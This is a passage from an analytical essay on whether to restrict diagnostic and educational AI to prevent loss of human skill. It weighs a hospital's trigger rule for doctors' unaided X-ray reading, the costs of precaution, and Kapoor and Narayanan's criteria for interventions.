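Some doctors would find the rule paternalistic, and could reasonably ask why their unaided rate matters if they find 97% of fractures with the software. It matters mainly when the software fails or misses a fracture, because patients bear the risk in both cases. The same reasoning wouldn't justify restricting an adult who lets a chatbot write letters to friends. Compulsory limits on lost skill therefore make most sense where other people depend on the skill. For private use, it seems enough to publish what researchers find and let people decide.

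The measurements could also be used to punish individual doctors, a danger that Angioni and Di Bello stress for their own proposal. Doctors who feared for their jobs would have good reason to skip the checks or record vague answers. Publishing only the hospital's total would reduce that fear but would make it harder to find the few doctors who need help.

### The case for acting sooner

By the time the hospital reaches its limit, the damage may be hard to undo, because the senior doctors who learned without AI may have retired, leaving few people able to teach the others. This is the best argument for restricting a tool before anyone has proved that doctors are losing skills.

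Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time the precaution takes. Hiding the marks until the doctor has recorded a reading might take 20 seconds per X-ray. For the other 36,000 X-rays, this would take 200 hours a year, or 600 hours over the three years before the chart would probably signal. Suppose waiting would mean retraining 40 doctors for 100 hours each, or 4,000 hours in all, and acting early would prevent this. The precaution would then be worthwhile if the chance of needing that retraining was above 15%, even without counting harm to patients.

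The colonoscopy studies don't settle whether the chance is that high for experienced doctors. The case is stronger for trainees, because experiments have more consistently found that people learn less when AI gives them the answers, and trainees who never acquire a skill can't fall back on it. From the day it installs the software, the hospital could have trainees read every X-ray unaided first, and wait for the chart before asking the same of everyone else.

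Supporters of resilience are wary of such precautions. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary, and so harder to justify, if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. They also warn that demands for restriction tend to escalate, and ask people who propose restrictions to specify where they would stop.

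They were writing about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but their questions are useful for slow harms too. A national ban on diagnostic AI until someone proved it safe would do badly on the first test and probably the second. The hospital's trigger does much better because it restricts experienced doctors only after a measured loss, places most of the burden on the hospital that chose the software, and states in advance when the restriction ends. Regular unaided practice also makes the hospital more resilient, since it can keep working when the software fails.

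The disagreement is sharper where early action would be expensive and late action might not work. If schools waited ten years for firm evidence that AI was weakening students' writing, a generation of students would already have left. To build resilience, schools would have to start measuring unaided writing and training teachers now. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American governments have so far done little to build resilience, partly because it needs money and cooperation between many agencies. If a school system won't pay to test unaided writing, it can't rely on a trigger that depends on the results, and the argument for a cheap restriction from the start becomes much stronger.
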